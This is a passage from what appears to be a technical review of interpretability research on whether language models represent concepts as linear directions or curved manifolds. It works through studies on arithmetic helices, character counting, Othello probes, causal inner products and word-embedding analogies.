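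To check whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's activation with the one that the helix formula gives for *a*. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer that is correct when the first number is *a*. For comparison, they repeated this with *a*'s full activation, its first nine principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most), and a polynomial with nine terms.

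| Task | Full activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than the nine principal components, even though these are designed to capture more of the variance than any other nine dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula cannot fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. The principal components did better on three of the other tasks, which suggests that the activations for numbers contain structure that the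 helix misses.

The helix may also explain how some models solve calendar problems. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), a group centred on the interpretability company Goodfire, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computes an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. It also represents the months on a circle, but does not use that circle for the addition. The features that represent the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than the circle's period of 12.

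The finding narrows Engels and colleagues' claim that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Llama seems to take its input from the circle of months, add using a general mechanism for numbers, and put the answer back on the circle. That would also explain why Llama 3 8B and Mistral did badly on plain questions like "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which have the same structure as the weekday problems. But the result does not favour single directions over circles, because features with periods of 5 and 10 are circles too.

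### A curve for counting characters

The best-understood example in a commercial model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Because the model receives tokens rather than letters, it has to compute how many characters the current line contains. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

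An accurate linear probe is not enough to show that a quantity lies along a line. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, which would usually count as clear evidence of a linear feature. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe can do well on such a curve as long as the curve keeps advancing in some direction, just as height alone identifies a position on a spiral staircase.

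The model uses this curve. When the researchers removed the six-dimensional subspace, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the part of the activation in this subspace with its average for another count, the model moved the line break to match.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single dimension would not be enough. One is that if 150 counts lie along a line, either neighbouring counts are too close to tell apart reliably or the largest counts need very long vectors. Long vectors work poorly because transformers rescale activations between steps. A curve can keep the counts apart without making any vector much longer than the others.

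The other reason is that an attention head compares two vectors by taking a dot product after a linear transformation. Suppose the model stored the character count i and the line width k as single numbers. The head's score would be proportional to i·k, which simply grows with i and has no peak near the end of the line. If the two quantities are instead angles on a circle, the dot product is

cos(θᵢ − θₖ)

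which is largest when the angles match. Rotating one circle by a fixed amount moves the peak to counts slightly below the width, so that the head responds when the line is about to end.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar with its more complicated curves. In the residual stream, the directions for the count and the width are weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the head transforms them, the cosine is close to 1 for counts just below the width. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

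Modell and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. If a model stores a quantity z along a single direction, a linear readout can only compute expressions of the form wz + c. If it stores the quantity on a curve through the points (1, z, z²), the same kind of readout can compute any quadratic expression. Take the question of whether a temperature is between 15 and 25 degrees. The expression

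−z² + 40z − 375

is positive exactly in that range, so a neuron could detect mild weather in one step. A neuron that reads only z would respond to everything above or below some threshold. So ease of use, which Elhage and colleagues cite in favour of directions, can also favour curves.

However, the last step of the line-breaking computation is close to the linear picture. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature, and a flat boundary separates words that fit on the line from words that do not. When Gurnee and colleagues applied this boundary to real text, a random line break scored higher than a random non-break 91% of the time.

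### Activations as sums of curves

If models use curves widely, the shape of each curve should match its concept. Modell and colleagues predicted a loop for dates and an open curve for the years of a century, and they found both. In an embedding model from OpenAI, dates lay around a loop in calendar order, and colour names lay around another loop in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 lay along an open curve. The rank correlation between their position on the curve and their true order was more than 0.99.

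The same work gives a condition under which lengths along the curve match distances between the values themselves. Suppose that the cosine between the vectors for two nearby values depends only on the distance d between those values, as g(d²), with g(0) = 1. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between their endpoints is then

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

Every short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step between values, and so is every longer path along the curve. This ratio does not apply to straight lines through the surrounding space. On a circle of months, for example, the straight line from January to July passes through the centre, which represents no month, while the path along the circle passes through April.

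Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also from the Goodfire group, turned these ideas into a general model of activations, the additive mixture of manifolds. Every concept i has its own manifold Mᵢ, and an activation is the sum

h = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), over the concepts i that are active

The point mᵢ on Mᵢ is the concept's current value, and the function fᵢ gives that value's location in activation space. Only a few concepts are active at once, as in the sparse sum of directions. That sum is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. The points of a ray are numbers t ≥ 0, and fᵢ(t) = tWᵢ for a fixed vector Wᵢ, so the activation is t₁W₁ + t₂W₂ + …, which is the formula of Elhage and colleagues. To include the months, one can add a term (cos θ)u + (sin θ)v, where u and v are perpendicular vectors and θ is the time of year. The general model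 keeps addition and sparsity and drops only the requirement that each concept has one direction.

Bhalla and colleagues treat this as a working model and do not claim that networks satisfy it. They call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

They tested whether positions along these curves in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B affect the model's behaviour. For temperature, they used sentences like "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and averaged the activations within each of several temperature ranges. They then took one sentence from the middle of the scale and moved its activation in small steps from each average to the next. They added ", which is" to the sentence and tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and as expected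 as the activation moved. They ran similar tests on ages, years, colours and days of the week.

This is good evidence that the positions between two averages are meaningful in the model. It is weaker evidence for curvature, because moving along a straight feature in small steps would also change the output smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues themselves list temperature and age as lines. A better test would compare a path along the curve with a straight path across it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) bears on this comparison. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that moving activations along the manifold shifts the model's choices smoothly, while moving them off it can destroy the text's fluency.

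### Codes that no subspace can separate

Supporters of the linear view can reply that all of these curves lie in small flat subspaces: a plane for the days, six dimensions for the character count and nine for the numbers in addition problems. Linear probes can read the coordinates within each subspace, and researchers can edit one subspace without changing the others. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

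This reply does not apply to an encoding that Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units, which are recurrent networks that compress everything they have read into one vector. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. Every network learned the task, repeating at least 95% of sequences without error.

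On the linear view, each position in the sequence should have its own subspace. In the smallest networks, a token instead has the same direction wherever it occurs, and the length of its vector indicates its position. In simplified form, the network stores the sequence a, b, c as

h = a + 0.1b + 0.01c

The model outputs the largest term, a, and subtracts it from h. This leaves b as the largest term, and the model repeats the process. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. Since all positions share the same directions, no subspace contains only the second token.

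The researchers tested which code a network used by editing the stored vector to change particular tokens and checking whether the network then repeated the changed sequence. One method replaced a subspace for each position, and another replaced subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The onion method added the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, scaled to the right length for that position.

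| Size of the stored vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion method worked even on the large networks, which have a subspace for each position, so its success does not show which code a network uses. More importantly, both subspace methods failed on the two smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to a lack of space. A separate direction for each of 30 tokens in each of nine positions would require 270 directions in a vector of 48 or 64 numbers, whereas the onion code needs only 30.

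The result refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis for neural networks in general, since some networks learn a code that is not linear even in the broader sense. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the onion code appeared only in small recurrent networks and gives access to the tokens only in sequence, which suits repetition but few other tasks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers might learn something similar, because transformers also have to fit many features into a limited space, but did not test this.

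### When a model uses a line despite the curve

Another possible defense of the linear view is that a model may use only one direction of a concept for a given task, even if the concept lies on a curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, 2,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and asked for the larger number in each. The numbers lay on a visible curve in the model's activations, but the researchers could often change which number the model chose by replacing only the activation's position along a single direction in layer 13.

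They then traced the comparison through the model. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number, y₁, to the position of the second, y₂. The activation there contains the sum

v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions and the functions f₁ and f₂ turn each number into a distance along its direction. The spacing between numbers can be uneven. The sum lies in a plane within the 3,584-dimensional residual stream, and a straight line across that plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. Changing the two directions separately had almost the same effect on the model's answer as replacing the whole plane, which suggests that the two numbers combine by simple addition.

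Twelve neurons then do much of the comparison. Six in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of numbers or compare the two numbers within such ranges. Six in layer 15 combine these results into a comparison over the whole range. The model stores the outcome along one direction, as a nearly binary signal of which position holds the larger number. When the researchers copied this kind of signal from the pair (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), the model answered 3, because the signal marked the first number as larger. When given three numbers, the model again relied on one direction for each.

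These findings are compatible with the helix for addition. A comparison needs only the order of the numbers, which a line can preserve, while the last digit of a sum depends on a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The findings are harder to reconcile with the character-counting study, which also involves comparing two quantities. But Hindupur and colleagues chose numbers with different first digits and at least 10 apart, so they never asked the model to compare 47 with 48. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to tell whether a word is one character too long, and a single line is least suited to such close comparisons. Hindupur and colleagues also limit their claim to ordered quantities that do not repeat, and note that they showed the directions are sufficient to change the answer, but did not show that they are necessary to produce it.

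### Splitting activations into straight and curved parts

All of these studies examine either concepts that researchers had reason to suspect were curved or a few that stood out in a search, so we cannot infer from them what share of a typical activation is curved. In November 2026, Mackey and colleagues proposed a way to split any activation into a mostly straight part and a mostly curved part without first identifying its features.

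The method uses the tangent space at each point on a surface, which contains the directions in which one can start moving without leaving the surface. Suppose a straight feature contributes ac to an activation, where c is its direction and a its strength. Changing the strength moves the activation along c, so the tangent space contains c and also the contribution ac. If the feature instead lies on a circle around the origin, its contribution (cos θ, sin θ) can move only along (−sin θ, cos θ). The dot product of these two vectors is zero, so the contribution is perpendicular to the tangent direction.

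Take an activation with one feature of each kind, where c, u and v are perpendicular vectors of length one:

h = 3c + (cos θ)u + (sin θ)v

Its tangent space contains c and the vector (−sin θ)u + (cos θ)v. Projecting h onto this space leaves 3c, the straight contribution. The remainder, called the normal part, is the circle's contribution. In principle, one can make this split without knowing c, u or v by estimating the tangent space.

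To estimate the tangent space in a transformer, Mackey and colleagues start from the input table. For each token in the text, they find the tokens with the most similar vectors and the main directions in which these neighbours differ. They then use the model's derivatives to calculate how small changes in those directions would move the activation at a later layer. They take the directions with the largest effects as the tangent space.

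They checked the method on a small network whose features they could find independently. The network had a 16-dimensional residual stream and performed two tasks: adding numbers modulo 53, so that 50 + 5 gives 2, and reproducing a list of eight values, most of them zero. It did the addition with two circles, which took up four dimensions, and stored the list in eight others. When they kept only the tangent part of each activation, the network reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its accuracy on addition fell to chance. With only the normal part, it added as well as before but could not reproduce the list.

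This was an easy case because the network had more dimensions than it needed, so there was no superposition, and its circles were almost perfect. The method could have more trouble with the circles in language models. Engels and colleagues note that the points for each day move outward as the feature gets stronger, which makes the overall shape more like a cone than a circle. The contribution of a day points outward, which is a tangent direction on a cone, so the method could count such a feature as straight. Mackey and colleagues describe the split as an approximation that is not guaranteed to detect every curved feature.

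They applied it to Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. To measure what the straight and curved parts of an activation each contained, they used the J-lens, a linear map that converts a middle-layer activation into token scores, based on how changes at that layer affect the last layer on average. On six sets of test prompts, they recorded how highly the lens ranked the relevant token given the full activation, only the straight part, or only the curved part.

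In Qwen, the straight part gave better rankings than the full activation on five of the six sets and matched it on the poetry set. In OLMo and LLaMA, the straight part also did better on prompts about several languages, typing errors and word associations, and about as well on poetry. The curved part alone did worse than the full activation on all four of these sets. On questions that required combining several facts, results varied between models.

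The exception was the arithmetic set, which tested whether the lens could find intermediate results in calculations with several operations. In OLMo, the curved part gave better rankings than the full activation. In LLaMA, either part alone did worse than the full activation, which suggests that both parts are needed. Both results fit the evidence that models add numbers on helices. Qwen did not show this exception. Hindupur and colleagues found comparisons along single directions in the same model family, although comparing two numbers is a different task from working through a calculation.

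The results suggest that most of what the lens can read from these models is represented linearly. But the J-lens applies one fixed linear map to every activation in a layer, so it works best for features whose directions stay the same across inputs. A feature that later layers use only after rotating it, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could affect the output and still be hard to detect with the lens.

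## The objection that the claim is too loose to test

Some researchers think the linear representation hypothesis, stated as "models represent features as directions", is too vague to rule anything out, because it doesn't specify which features it covers, in which models, or what would count as a failure. If they are right, the circle of months is not evidence against it.

### A strong form and a weak form

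*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the claim, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all or the vast majority this way. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence for the weak form was already good but gave little support to the strong form. Researchers who look for directions will find examples whether or not those examples are typical.

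The difference matters in practice because one proposal for checking that a model is safe is to list all its features and inspect each one. This works only if the strong form is true, since the list would miss anything the model stores in another way. Smith's example is a chess program that chooses one move over another because of a very deep search. There may be no vector that contains the reasons for that choice.

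Lee and colleagues state the strong form as a claim about all features. That version is false, because language models place the days of the week on a circle and some recurrent networks store sequences in an onion code. Smith's version covers only "the vast majority" of features, so a few counterexamples cannot refute it. Testing it would require counting a model's features, and it is unclear how to do that. For example, "dog" could count as one feature or as a combination of features for the breeds.

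The weak form has the opposite problem, which is that no number of failures can make it false. One good example makes it true, and its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on this form, and they doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. They also note that evidence for it does not accumulate as it would for a law of physics. A result for one feature may not carry over to another, even if both have the same name. Studies of "gender", for instance, have used both word pairs like "king" and "queen" and sentences that reveal a bias about nurses. New models also keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested.

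### How a new label changed the verdict on Othello

Whether a feature appears to be linear can depend on how researchers name it, as a small network trained on Othello shows. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's only input was lists of moves, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it represented the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while the best non-linear probe, a small neural network, was wrong on 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

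In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether each stone belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
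| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each stone at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probes in this experiment were right 75% of the time, so they may have found almost nothing about colour. A non-linear probe does better because it can compute an exclusive-or, which is how colour is represented here.

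Nanda and his colleagues also tested whether the network uses the new directions. In 1,000 positions, they added a fixed vector to the activations to change the owner of one stone, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the added vector.

Relabelling could make the linear view look impossible to refute. Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics. Suppose a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects. One can call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. With enough freedom to rename, anything a network computes is linear under some name. The Othello labels are more than a convenient renaming, though, because they are simple and led to a new prediction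 that could have failed. The prediction was that adding one fixed vector would change the network's moves in the right way.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Even after researchers agree on a feature, they can mean different things by "linear". Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of the claim:

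- Subspace: the differences between the vectors of matched words, such as queen − king and woman − man, all point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector to an activation changes this concept and no others.

Park and his colleagues work at the last layer, where the dot product of the activation h with queen − king determines which of the two words is more probable. If woman − man points the same way, a single direction determines the more probable word in both pairs, so the subspace version implies the measurement version.

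Intervention needs a different vector. A steering vector for gender should not change any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the next word is English or French. Park and his colleagues call two such concepts causally separable. Gender and language qualify because all four combinations exist (king, queen, roi, reine). Suppose the vector for gender is (1, 1) and the vector for French is (0, 1). Adding (1, 1) to h also makes French words more likely, since (1, 1)·(0, 1) = 1. Adding (1, 0) instead affects only gender, since (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0.

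The causal inner product connects these two kinds of vector. It replaces the dot product with

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb

where the matrix M makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. In the example, M has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Gender and French then have an inner product of zero, and multiplying the gender vector by M gives (1, 0), the correct steering vector.

The ordinary dot product is only one possible inner product, and a model's scores don't determine which one is right. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation by the inverse of A's transpose, all the scores stay the same but the angles between concepts can change. To choose M, the matrix that defines the inner product, for a real model, Park and colleagues assume that knowing whether a random word in the vocabulary is French barely helps predict whether it is male or female. They then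 use M = Cov⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This is equivalent to whitening the vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. Their assumption also allows other choices of M, and they have no principle for picking one.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including 22 from BATS. For 26 of them, the difference between two matched words lined up with the average difference for the concept's other pairs much better than the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Most concepts were also nearly perpendicular to one another under the causal inner product, and steering worked as predicted. The steering result is not independent evidence, because only the dot products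 and the softmax come after the last layer, so the effect of an edit on the odds between two words can be calculated from the vectors.

### Nonsense concepts pass the same test

Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that almost any set of concepts comes out perpendicular. They reran the code from a follow-up study by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the theory to concepts without an opposite, such as "animal". The extended theory predicts that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal", and in Google's Gemma-2B it nearly is. But Golechha and his colleagues got similar results for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. They also got similar results for categories filled with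 random objects and for an untrained unembedding matrix.

Whitening explains much of this. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words in its vocabulary, whitening could make all the word vectors perpendicular, and any classification would then pass the test. Golechha and his colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six letters in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is also a "lant", a kind of blegg. Suppose each letter's vector has length one and each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. The dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is that of "blegg" with itself (3 × 1/9). Because these are equal, the vector from "blegg" to "lant" is perpendicular to "blegg".

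Gemma-2B has more words than dimensions, so this holds only approximately. But even random directions in its 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), random subspaces of a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions were 88.7° apart on average. An angle of 89° between two concepts is therefore no sign that a model has learned to separate them. Yet *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes causal inner products near zero as a sign that concepts are approximately separable.

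The objection does not apply to the first result on LLaMA-2, that matched word pairs share a direction. In so many dimensions, two vectors are very unlikely to be parallel by chance, and the random word pairs went through the same whitening but did not share a direction. The exceptions to perpendicularity are informative for the same reason. Verb-related concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the language pairs.

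Whitening can create artefacts, but it can also help autoencoders find features. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), an autoencoder trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors found no coherent features. The hierarchies also contain some real structure. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) assumed that closely related words occur together more often, and derived that the main axes of variation should separate broad groups first, such as plants and animals, and finer groups later. They found this order in both simple word vectors and Gemma 2B, whereas random vectors would not be expected to follow it. This shows that the model has learned the statistics of the text, but not that it has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

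### One feature at a time

Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with claims about single features. Each claim must name a model, a location in it, a feature f, a distribution of inputs, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at that location if there are a matrix W and a vector b for which

average loss(W·h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation for the input x. For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average is the error rate.

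The Othello results show why the choice of data and tolerance matters. In positions where black is about to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label. The best probe for "mine" was right on 99.6% of squares overall, so if these positions make up half of the total, it must be right on at least 99.2% of squares in them. On data containing only these positions, the colour of a stone is therefore linear in the same layer. Li and colleagues found that linear probes for colour had an error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights, compared with about 20% on the trained one. If the tolerance ε were 30%, an untrained network would count as representing the board. The definition lets researchers choose ε, so they need a baseline like this to choose it sensibly.

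All of this concerns whether a representation forms. Lee and colleagues ask separately whether the model uses the representation, which requires that editing it changes the output in the corresponding way. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer Othello network that represents the board linearly but does not use this information to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer network does.

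A network can also rely only partly on a feature it represents. From about move 30, the eight-layer network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board state. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler ways to find legal moves late in the game. But editing its representation of the board still changed its moves at that stage, so it continued to use the board to some extent.

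This approach sacrifices generality, because we cannot infer what to expect of the next feature from a hundred results about single features. Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why some features are linear in a given model and layer while others are not.

### Theory about the last layer, evidence from the middle

When researchers have to name the layer, the theory and the clearest evidence turn out to concern mostly different layers. Park and colleagues' proofs apply only to the last layer, as do those in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024). But in the studies that Lee and colleagues surveyed, the clearest linear structure usually appeared in middle layers. Probes for place and time stopped improving about halfway through the network. In a 28-layer model, probes and steering for traits such as truthfulness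 and sycophancy worked best at layer 15.

Lee and colleagues add that non-linear representations have appeared most often in the last layer. This point is less convincing because they place the helix for addition there, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J builds the helix for the sum in its middle layers.

The mismatch may arise partly because the studies cover different features. The theory is about properties of the next word, such as whether it is "king" or "queen". The middle-layer probes mostly test for properties of the text so far, such as its sentiment, and these may matter less once the model's prediction of the next word is nearly fixed. But this difference would not explain why the features in the middle layers are linear. The proofs do not explain it either, so they cannot justify using a linear probe at layer 15. This affects many papers, since the largest group in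 the survey assumes the hypothesis to justify linear methods.

### Which changes leave a representation the same

Researchers can agree on the model, layer, feature and data and still disagree about when two representations are the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, each of which treats a different set of transformations of the activations as changing only how a representation is described.

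Suppose activations have two coordinates and we double the first one everywhere. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because it is a difference between activations. A probe with weights (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between the two vectors falls from 1 to 0.8, even though every reading and every effect of steering is unchanged. Computers store both as lists of numbers, which makes this difference in behavior easy to overlook.

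| Transformations that count as harmless | What survives them |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Constant offsets, readings of refitted probes, the dimension of a subspace |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling, shifts | Also angles and cosines |
| Rotations, reflections, shifts | Also lengths, steering strength, an autoencoder's reconstruction error |

The claim that gender pairs share an offset survives everything in the table. The claim that gender and French are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product survives only the transformations in the second and third rows. The causal inner product does better, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors:

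(Aa)ᵀ(A·Cov·Aᵀ)⁻¹(Ab) = aᵀCov⁻¹b

So "perpendicular" has a stable meaning in Park and colleagues' theory. This does not answer Golechha and colleagues' objection that nearly everything is perpendicular in this sense.

In some places, the architecture determines which transformations leave the model's output unchanged. In an attention head that uses ordinary dot-product attention, one can multiply the matrix that produces the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the matrix that produces the keys. Every attention score stays the same, but the angles between keys can change. Yao and colleagues conclude that these angles are not a property of the function the model computes. They accept that the angles in a particular trained network are real facts about that network, but anyone who wants to generalise from them should check that they recur when the network is retrained.

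### A testable claim about Othello

A claim about the Othello network that meets these demands could look like this. The thresholds are illustrative, and researchers would have to set them before seeing the results.

| Part of the claim | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | The eight-layer network of Li and colleagues |
| Location | The seventh of the eight points in the residual stream that Nanda and colleagues probed |
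| Feature | Whether a square is empty, "mine" or "yours" |
| Data | New games of random legal moves, with either player to move |
| Formation | A linear probe is wrong on at most 1% of squares |
| Use | After edits in every layer that change a stone's owner, the top predictions contain fewer than 0.5 errors on average |
| Harmless transformations | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift |

The last row requires a small change to the experiment. Nanda and colleagues edited activations by adding the probe's own vector, which ties the result to the ordinary dot product. Adding the difference between the average activations for "mine" and "yours" instead would avoid this, because that difference transforms in the same way as the activations.

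With the original edits, the network meets both thresholds. The probe error is 0.4%, and the network averages 0.10 errors in its moves. If the feature is instead whether a square is empty, black or white, the claim fails the first threshold because the linear probe is wrong on about 25% of squares.

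## Why training on text would produce directions or curves

Several theories try to predict from a model's training text whether the model will represent a concept as a direction or a curve. In most of them, the geometry depends on a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects which words occur together. A variable with two values, such as gender, produces a constant step in one direction, while one that changes continuously, such as the time of year, produces a curve.

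### What word embeddings learn

The theory is most complete for word embeddings like those of word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one vector regardless of context. During training, word2vec raises the dot products of words that occur near each other and lowers those of random pairs. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, build on a result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, who identified what this training aims for. Apart from a constant, the ideal dot product for words i and j is

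log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and Pᵢ is the probability of word i by itself. The logarithm is zero if the two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often.

A few hundred dimensions cannot reproduce a table of these values for tens of thousands of words, so the vectors capture only part of it. To find out which part, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the training of a close approximation to word2vec exactly. The final vectors depend only on the statistics of the text and the training settings. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, write the result in terms of a normalised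 co-occurrence matrix M, which has one row and one column for each word:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

This is close to the logarithm above. For two words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69.

An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by M. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue λ. Coordinate μ of the vector for word i is

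wᵢμ = φᵢμ √|λμ|

where φᵢμ is the entry for word i in eigenvector number μ, counting from the largest eigenvalue down. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d leading eigenvectors, which are the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table. If the counts are simple enough, we can therefore work out the geometry of a group of words by hand.

### Gender and royalty form a parallelogram

Allen and Hospedales explained analogies through paraphrase. "King" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words found near "king" are the same ones found where "man" and "royal" occur together. The vector for "king" is then roughly the sum of the other two. Part of the error comes from how imperfect the paraphrase is, and part from how far "man" and "royal" depend on each other. This account gives a condition for an analogy to hold, but doesn't explain why so many relations in ordinary text would meet it.

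Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a reason why training on text would produce directions. They treat each word as a list of two-valued attributes, such as male or female and royal or not, and assume that each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the others. The co-occurrence ratio Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) is then a product with one factor per attribute.

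Suppose a language has four equally common words. The gender factor is 1.6 for words of the same gender and 0.4 for words of different genders, and the royalty factor is 1.8 for words that agree and 0.2 for words that differ. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so their ratio is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, which means they occur together 72% as often as chance predicts.

| | king | queen | man | woman |
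|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.88 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| queen | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| man | 0.32 | 0.08 | 2.88 | 0.72 |
| woman | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 2.88 |

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Let g be 1 for male words and −1 for female ones, and let r be 1 for royal words and −1 for the others. Every entry then follows one formula:

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)) = −0.73 + 0.69 gᵢgⱼ + 1.10 rᵢrⱼ

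The eigenvectors are the list of g values, the list of r values, and a constant list that gives every word the same coordinate and so cancels out of analogies. The coordinates for gender and royalty are ±√0.69 = ±0.83 and ±√1.10 = ±1.05:

- king (0.83, 1.05)
- queen (−0.83, 1.05)
- man (0.83, −1.05)
- woman (−0.83, −1.05)

The four words are the corners of a rectangle, and king − man + woman gives (−0.83, 1.05), which is exactly queen.

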